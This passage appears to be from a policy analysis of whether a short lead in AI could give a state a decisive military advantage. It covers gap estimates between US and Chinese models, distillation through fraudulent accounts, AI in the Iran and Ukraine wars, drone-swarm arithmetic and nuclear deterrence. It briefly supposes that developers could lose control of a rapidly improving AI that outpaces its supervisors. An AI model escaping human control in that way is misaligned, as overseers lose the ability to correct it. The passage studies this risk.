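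Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging weapons with tiny drones, and intercepting any remaining missiles. Pruet and colleagues take the danger to submarines seriously. They point out that if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress. Their example is hypothetical, however, and nobody has shown that AI can find every submarine at once.

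Aschenbrenner himself gives a strong reason to doubt that a lead would last. He thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a finished automated AI researcher that it could use to start its own intelligence explosion. He therefore wanted the companies to secure their secrets quickly.

Aschenbrenner also values a lead because it would leave time for safety work. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe, he argues, while a country two months ahead would feel unable to stop. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI.

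### What companies and governments say

Anthropic has become more cautious about how long a lead would last. In an early pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it said that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies "may be able to" turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage.

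Amodei returned to the idea in a 2025 essay on export controls, which 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes at length. He argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most capable models, at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but he saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead would become durable, because AI can help make better AI. This is the temporary-edge claim, with permanent dominance as a possible result. The change in tone from the pitch may not be entirely a change of mind, since the pitch was about companies and the essay was about countries.

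In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. That makes it more plausible that AI could speed up AI research. But researchers also have to choose experiments and find enough chips to run them, so automating 90 percent of the programming need not make research ten times faster.

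Mitre (2025) raised the possibility of a sudden advantage in RAND testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, but did not predict it. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced an AI equal to a million top programmers. Such a system might be a "wonder weapon", able to launch a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not retaliate with one of its own. Mitre also said that adopting a technology had historically mattered more than inventing it, citing Horowitz. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon and to plan for China getting ahead.

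*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, accepts that a state with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, but argues that the race itself would be dangerous. As Pimpale summarises the argument, states that expect a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage have a strong incentive to stop it first, by hacking its AI projects or physically attacking them. Both are currently feasible. A small but visible lead might therefore provoke an attack that ends the lead.

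Pruet and colleagues, writing in February 2026, think this danger depends on how suddenly AI improves. If capability rises gradually as developers add computing power, a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If capability jumps, the state may decide that waiting is too dangerous. In an intermediate case, AI becomes extraordinarily good at a few things, such as hacking, but stays ordinary at others. They don't say which case is most likely, and nobody they interviewed was confident of predicting the outcome.

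The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", wording that Pimpale compares with *Situational Awareness*. The phrase leaves open whether dominance in AI would bring dominance over other countries, and for how long.

### What permanent dominance would require

Amadori and colleagues divide the dominance doctrine into three steps: automated research gives the leader in AI a lead that nobody can close, the leader turns that lead into military superiority, and it uses that superiority to neutralise its opponents. The doctrine also assumes that people can keep control of superintelligence. Pimpale adds that an advantage is decisive only if the leader could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, and might plausibly be willing to do so.

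Together, these steps and the objections give eight premises. The permanent-dominance claim depends on all of them, at least when the rival has nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it were true. The chance that all eight were true would then be about 17 percent.

1. AI systems can do most AI research, and progress then becomes much faster. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments could prevent this.
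2. One side is far enough ahead when this happens to reach much more capable AI well before its rivals. A lead of three months means little if the process takes ten years.
3. Rivals cannot close the gap by stealing models, using published research or making the same discoveries themselves.
4. The leader keeps control of its own AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them.
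5. The leader can turn better AI into weapons or other means of coercion, and field them before its rivals catch up.
6. Those means can prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating with enough weapons to make the attack not worth it.
7. Rivals do not notice the danger in time, or they notice it but cannot stop the leading project by sabotage or war.
8. The leader is willing to use its advantage, and uses it to gain lasting control over what its rivals can build.

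## How large are AI leads now, and do they reach the battlefield?

The best American AI models are between a few weeks and eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on who measures the lead and how. Speaking at Harvard in October 2026, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser until January 2025, put the lead at "six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

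### Turning test scores into months

Researchers have to estimate an AI lead in months indirectly. They test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and work out how long ago the leader scored as well as the follower does now.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the highest-scoring Chinese model so far and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. The gap is the time since that date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, so the gap reached 14 months. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four.

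Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 started about five months behind. By 28 May it was more than six months behind. Estimates of the gap made in the week of a big Chinese release therefore tend to be low.

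Those scores come from a later Epoch AI study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two gaps are similar. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of recalculations using resampled test results. The gap would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

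The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a longer gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. CAISI borrowed its method from the analysis of exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of solving the task = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then scales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should have a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

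In DeepSeek's own test results, its model matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference between these results and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so the test could show little gap between them. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing in the AI race, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

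Other estimates give the lead as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Earlier editions of the index took this figure from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers and the best models have ratings of roughly 1,500. If the 2026 edition did the same, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, meaning people preferred the American model about 56 percent of the time. The percentage depends on an arbitrary scale, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing how people voted. Converting it into months would also require knowing how fast the leader has been improving.

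| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Best model from each country | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with some private tests | 8 months |
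| DeepSeek's own tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with tests DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | After September 2026 | Top models from each country | 3 percent, down from 9 in May |
| Jake Sullivan | October 2026 | Overall judgement | About 6 months |

### Kimi K3 and unreleased models

Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, made the gap look much smaller when it came out on 16 July 2026. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat both models in Arena's front-end coding tests, a result that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted with earlier estimates of a six- to twelve-month lag. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank,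 wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

A week after the release, British and American government institutes got different results in tests of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choice, and Kimi K3 did so with none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

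The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between what a criminal could get from American and Chinese models was therefore probably smaller than the test scores suggest.

Kimi K3 scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, 158 to 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by SCSP, an American think tank. In May the index had put GPT-5.5, released in April, at 158, so Kimi K3 was roughly three months behind when it was released. This is only approximate, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* adds that a preliminary, unofficial score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score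 is right, Kimi K3 was a good model, but about as good as earlier Chinese progress predicted.

American companies have since released stronger models. If no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3, the gap, measured from GPT-5.5's release date, would have grown to more than seven months by early December. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have also released new models, so the real gap may be smaller.

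All these estimates also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026 and announced it in April, but did not release it to the public. RANE notes that the rankings that put Kimi K3 third did not include Mythos. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but a company trying to catch up has more reason to release quickly. The private American lead is therefore probably longer than the public one, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

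### What closes the gap

Rivals can sometimes catch up without any contact with the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published a paper explaining how it worked.

Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves keep it secret. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. Nobody has shown publicly how much such thefts have improved any Chinese model.

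The best-documented shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic later attributed 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a news report on the site of the radio station WDEZ.

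These counts come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and they don't show how much the copying helped. SCSP attributes only about 150,000 of the earlier exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek built the stronger reputation. SCSP also warns that one can't infer from the narrowing gap alone that distillation caused it, because Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

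Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other.

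Distillation can make a follower's lag very short, but it can't put the follower ahead, and it stops working if the leader stops selling access to its model. The size of today's gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, data and researchers from what they get from the United States. If most of their progress comes from what they get from the United States, they would slow down too.

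### What keeps it open

Sullivan attributed the American lead largely to chips. He said China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer, but that smuggling and renting computers abroad raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. If those figures are right, about nine-tenths of China's effective supply depends on getting around American export controls.

The US government restricted the renting in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre if the data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3. It expects that losing them all would increase the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. Moonshot is looking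 for computers in Europe, while Z.ai has begun using a data centre with Chinese chips.

Scarcity also pushes companies to use resources more efficiently. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, released in November, matches models three or four times its size. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a headline figure of up to nine months for the possible future lag, which would only return the gap to roughly CAISI's April estimate.

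A leader can also keep its best model away from rivals and criminals. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software before others had models able to exploit them. The model found thousands of serious flaws, much faster than people could write, test and install repairs. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the findings.

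Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the British institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts in July, about three months later, and Moonshot had promised to let anyone download the model by the end of that month. The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows that these models could break into a well-run company. But three months is short compared with the years some organisations take to update old software.

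Anthropic has since narrowed the restriction. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### AI in the war with Iran

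When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. By then it included the AI model Claude. American newspapers reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed in March that they were using AI. He said it could do in seconds what had once taken hours or days, and that people still decided what to shoot at.

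AI probably made the bombing faster, but it's much harder to show that AI changed the result. The attackers also had far better aircraft and intelligence, and Israel had already bombed Iran almost freely the previous June. More targets did not bring a quick political victory. Iran kept firing missiles and drones and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and its government was still in power when a ceasefire began in April.

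Speed also did not correct bad information. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to press accounts of a preliminary American inquiry, outdated target data still showed the building as part of a neighbouring military base. No public evidence shows that AI picked the school.

The war is also weak evidence about small leads in AI models. Iran could have downloaded an open-weight model roughly as good as the best American ones of mid-2025, but it had no comparable satellites, aircraft or targeting network to connect the model to.

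### AI in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the AI that matters most at the front is usually a small image-recognition program on a cheap chip. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres before impact, but a drone that can lock onto a target can finish the attack without the link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

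That would make each drone roughly four to eight times as effective, a very large gain by the standards of earlier weapons. But neither side kept such gains to itself for long. Russia also put target recognition on its drones, and in 2024 it began using many drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jamming can't affect. This countermeasure needed no AI, and Ukraine copied it within months.

Drones of all kinds now cause most of the casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and have made it very dangerous to move near the front in daylight. They have not enabled fast advances, and Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. A lead in the largest AI models made little difference to any of this, because those models are too big to run on a small drone.

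### How fast the Pentagon adopts AI

To use AI, an armed force has to build a system around a model and then update the model inside it. Building the system takes far longer. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and in March 2026 it decided to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own budget. By that measure, the fielding time (F in the first section) for the whole system was about nine years, although some units were using it much earlier.

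Replacing the model can be much quicker. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to make new models available to its users within 30 days of their public release. If it can do that, a six-month lead gives American forces about five months with a better model than China's. In that time they would still have to learn what the new model does well and where it fails, and then use it to achieve something.

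Delays caused by contracts and politics can use up those months. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir after a deal in late 2024. It was still the only frontier model there in early 2026, though OpenAI and Google were selling models about as good. So for more than a year, the American military could not use some of the country's best models for its most secret work.

Hegseth then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Because Claude was already part of working systems, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to remove it, the same length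 as Sullivan's estimate of the American lead over China.

The armed forces kept using Claude against Iran while Anthropic and the government fought in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related measure. Also in April, the American press reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview.

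## Would a small lead in AI meet the historical conditions?

A common estimate puts the American lead in AI at six months, about as long as Britain's lead in airborne radar over the U-boats in 1943. For an AI lead to matter as much, the leading country would have to deploy its AI systems on the battlefield in useful numbers, with an organisation able to use them, against an opponent they could defeat.

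### Could the lead widen?

Past leads usually shrank because rivals learned from the leader, while the leader's weapon did little to help it invent the next one faster. The needle gun, for example, did not help Prussia design a better rifle. But AI already does most of the programming at Anthropic, so a company with better AI may improve its AI faster.

Whether the gap then grows depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that AI twice as capable does research twice as fast. Suppose also that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and that each later doubling requires k times as much research as the one before. Then

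time for the nth doubling = 12 × (k/2)ⁿ⁻¹ months

How far a six-month lead puts the leader ahead in capability depends on k. If k is 1.5, the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, after 45 months, the rival has not quite finished its sixth, and the leader's AI is about 17 times as capable. If k is 3, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. When the leader finishes its third, the rival is more than three-quarters of the way through its third, and the leader's AI is less than 20 percent more capable.

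Nobody knows the real value of k. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats it as an open question whether AI progress will get harder in this way. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up with the leader than to move ahead, especially for a rival that can distil the leader's models. More efficient algorithms might avoid those diminishing returns, but only if AI can keep finding them.

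Experiments are another bottleneck. Suppose that thinking and programming take up 70 percent of a research project, and waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips takes up the rest. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 37 percent as long, which makes research only 2.7 times as fast. Even if thinking and programming took no time at all, research would be only 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a tenfold speed-up, so the waiting would have to be cut tenfold as well. Better AI might reduce the waiting somewhat by choosing more informative experiments or running smaller ones.

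Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They think this would require an extremely fast or sudden jump in capability. If the gains came gradually, other states would see the leader's advantage growing well in advance, and could steal its work or attack its data centres. The technology would also spread across borders, as electricity and computers did.

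Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about levels of capability. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with only today's AI, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat one whose AI is a step behind. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. It would also have to prevent theft of its AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies are unlikely to have security good enough to stop a determined state any time soon.

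A sudden jump in capability would therefore do the most to make a small lead decisive, but it would also make the AI harder to control. Researchers would have little time to check whether safety methods that worked on one system still worked on a much more capable one. If they lost control of the more capable system, no state would hold the lead. Few earlier weapons posed this kind of problem, although the descendants of the Moroccan musketeers who conquered Timbuktu came to rule the city for themselves rather than for Morocco.

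### Better aircraft or more of them?

RAND's main work on how AI might change fighting is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published in January 2026. Burdette et al. (2026) examine quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They conclude that American forces should look for ways to use AI in "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

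The argument for mass uses Lanchester's square law, which measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 300 robotic fighters meet 950 cheaper aircraft, each one-ninth as effective. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger has 950², or 902,500. The cheaper aircraft win, with about 304 left.

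The larger force could also cost less. China's J-20 stealth fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more than an opponent that relied on quality, but cheap autonomous aircraft might remove that extra expense.

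RAND based the ninefold advantage on the Me 262's estimated superiority over the P-51 Mustang, and treated it as about the best that any side could expect against a capable opponent. The Me 262's actual advantage was much smaller. On the four days for which Price gives figures, the Allies lost about 44 aircraft to jets and shot down 36 jets in combat, though many of the Allied aircraft were bombers and many of the jets were trying to land. One aircraft from 1945 can't set a limit on what superintelligence might design. The ninefold figure is safer as a limit for leads of a few months, which would probably bring a much smaller advantage.

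Suppose both sides have similar drones, and better software makes one side's drones 1.5 times as effective. Under the square law, the other side needs only about 22 percent more drones to cancel that advantage. China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones, could probably build the extra drones.

AI could still remove some of the shortages that ruined the Me 262. Autonomous aircraft don't need trained pilots, and an air force can store them for years like missiles. It could also field better software on all of them within days, but only if it already has the aircraft. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions before it becomes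 a weapon.

*The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that drone swarms can make attacking practical again, after cheap sensors and long-range weapons made it deadly to gather forces in one place. Large numbers of drones won't achieve this without a clear idea of how to use them, and the same was true of tanks in 1940. Fearon expects AI to help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can detect them. The war in Ukraine has so far fit Fearon's forecast better.

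### Hiding, commanding and hacking

Better AI should make it easier to find enemy forces by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. RAND researchers think AI may help the hiding side just as much. It could direct large numbers of decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The searching side would see many possible targets without knowing which were real.

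The researchers support this with a result from computer science. Combining data from many sensors into a correct picture is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an army does not need a perfect solution to every case and often needs only a good guess about where a tank is. A stronger argument is that an AI, however intelligent, cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

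Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops already practise changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that enemy AI misidentifies them. The troops also learn to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp its computers with noise. Just as the foil strips over Hamburg beat a good German radar without copying it, a follower doesn't need AI as good as the leader's if it can make the leader's AI unreliable.

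RAND expected less change in command. It expected armies to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. It did not expect AI to let one general run the whole battle, or autonomous weapons to make generals unnecessary. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI can make both smarter and still leave each without the other's information, particularly when the enemy is jamming the radios between them.

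A brief lead could more plausibly be decisive in cyberattacks, because they need no factory and an attacker can use a new method at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean towards the view that cyberspace favours attackers, but there is no consensus. RAND's researchers think AI could help defenders more in the long run, because it can remove flaws from software before anyone uses the software. They add that attackers would also target the defenders' own AI, and that losing it would be dangerous.

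New software written by better AI doesn't fix the old software that power stations and armies already run. The flaws that Mythos Preview found suggest that, for some months or years, AI may find vulnerabilities in this old software faster than people can fix them. A small lead could be very valuable during that time, but turning it into victory would still be difficult. Victims can often restore their computers from backups, so the attacker would need to achieve something lasting before the victims recovered.

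### From a better model to a victory

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with electricity in *Engines of Power* (2023). Both are general-purpose technologies, which can improve almost every part of an economy. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change war broadly but slowly, and largely through indirect effects such as more productive factories. Practical electric generators appeared in the 1870s, but armies needed decades to build on them with radios, modern factories and eventually radar. The countries that gained most had strong electrical industries, whether or not they had made the original discoveries.

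If AI follows the same course as electricity, a six-month lead in building the best model will matter very little. But AI may be adopted faster. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, while a company can give a new model to millions of users in a day. AI might also do some of the adapting that people had to do for electricity, such as rewriting old software or planning supplies. Physical changes would still take time, as would deciding who should trust the new system with what.

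In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the path from a good model to a win into stages. A country first has to develop and deploy better AI. That AI then has to give it a specific competitive advantage. Finally, the country needs a "theory of victory", an explanation of how the advantage will produce the result it wants despite the opponent's efforts to stop it.

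Lohn uses examples from chess, athletics, finance and other fields to show that AI's effect can be decisive, substantial, negligible or harmful. He expects some decisive advantages, but thinks bottlenecks outside AI and enemy countermeasures will limit their number. One side's superiority in AI may also be "too small and fleeting" to provide many of them. In the war with Iran, AI probably gave American forces an advantage in choosing targets quickly, but this advantage did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

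According to Lohn, the United States has mostly relied on two theories of victory, dominance and denial. Dominance means becoming strong enough to force a weaker competitor to comply, and denial means keeping the competitor from reaching its goals, for example by restricting its access to chips. A small lead suits denial better, because a country that only wants to delay its rival can succeed for a while without being strong enough to force it to comply.

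Other work suggests that the American military's main difficulty is organisational. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation the Pentagon wants. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, compares ways of buying military AI and concludes that the American gap is institutional, not technological. Ruzic thinks scarcity has pushed adversaries to make cheaper and deadlier choices than well-funded Western programmes do.

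These findings count against a lead that has to spread through a whole army, but they matter less for a weapon that a few specialists can use. In 1945 the United States needed only one special unit to drop the atomic bombs, and a cyberattack might need even fewer people. If a small AI lead could win a war quickly, it would probably be through a weapon of this kind, but the weapon would have to do far more damage than any cyberattack has so far.

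### A rival with nuclear weapons

Prussia had to defeat Austria's army before it could threaten Vienna. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, and Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to change this. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. A country that used AI to become much richer than a nuclear-armed rival would still not be able to conquer it.

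To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept those that survived. Suppose the rival has 200 launchers, and the leader has the same chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
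| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even with a 99 percent chance of success against each launcher, an attacker would usually leave the rival with enough weapons to destroy a city or two. The attacker would also need different methods against submarines, lorries carrying missiles, aircraft and buried stores, and all the attacks would have to work at almost the same time. No one could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success, and a government that acted on the estimate would risk losing cities if it were wrong.

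The table assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently, but they might not. One cyberattack on the command system could stop all of them from firing. Fearon proposes disconnecting such systems from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with codes printed on paper. The attacker would also have to destroy the weapons before the rival repaired the system.

Missile defence faces similar problems. A rival could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state might even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's country in advance. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also concluded that AI was unlikely to end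 mutual nuclear deterrence.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, takes the opposite view from Fearon. It notes that military planners have long considered nuclear strikes aimed at an enemy's nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive, but they think that AI could help locate submarines and missiles, and that fast autonomous weapons could attack command centres.

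The best reply to Fearon is that a rival may not have time to adopt his countermeasures, most of which work only if they are in place before the leader strikes. A state can move its launchers or put bombers in the air within hours, but new submarines take years to build. If AI made submarines easy to detect within a few months, a rival might not be able to replace its submarine force in time. But nuclear states have already spent decades hiding their weapons from every detection method they could imagine, so the leader would need to beat those defences as well as any new ones.

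Fearon accepts that AI leads could decide smaller contests. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces, who had no nuclear weapons. China might use better AI targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The outcome of such a war would be uncertain, and even a brief advantage could matter if it lasted through the first weeks. The losing side could still threaten to use nuclear weapons, so the result would depend partly on which side cared more about Taiwan.

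### When leaders believe a lead is decisive

States act on what their leaders believe about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most likely path from an AI race to war is a preventive attack of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A state might hack or bomb AI projects, or threaten or kill researchers, even if its rival's lead could never have given the rival control over anyone.

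Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, its lead will be small, but if they can't, they may decide that only force will stop the leader. The leader could escape this if its rivals did not understand what was coming, but that would remove much of the reason to race. It could also escape by hiding the project, though this looks difficult when the project uses enormous data centres, or if its rivals expected to win the race themselves, which requires a very close race.

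Beliefs also determine whether states race. In Katzke and Futerman's simple model, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p points on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent.

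People who favour racing think a state does best when it races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a different set of payoffs, then change them in two steps.

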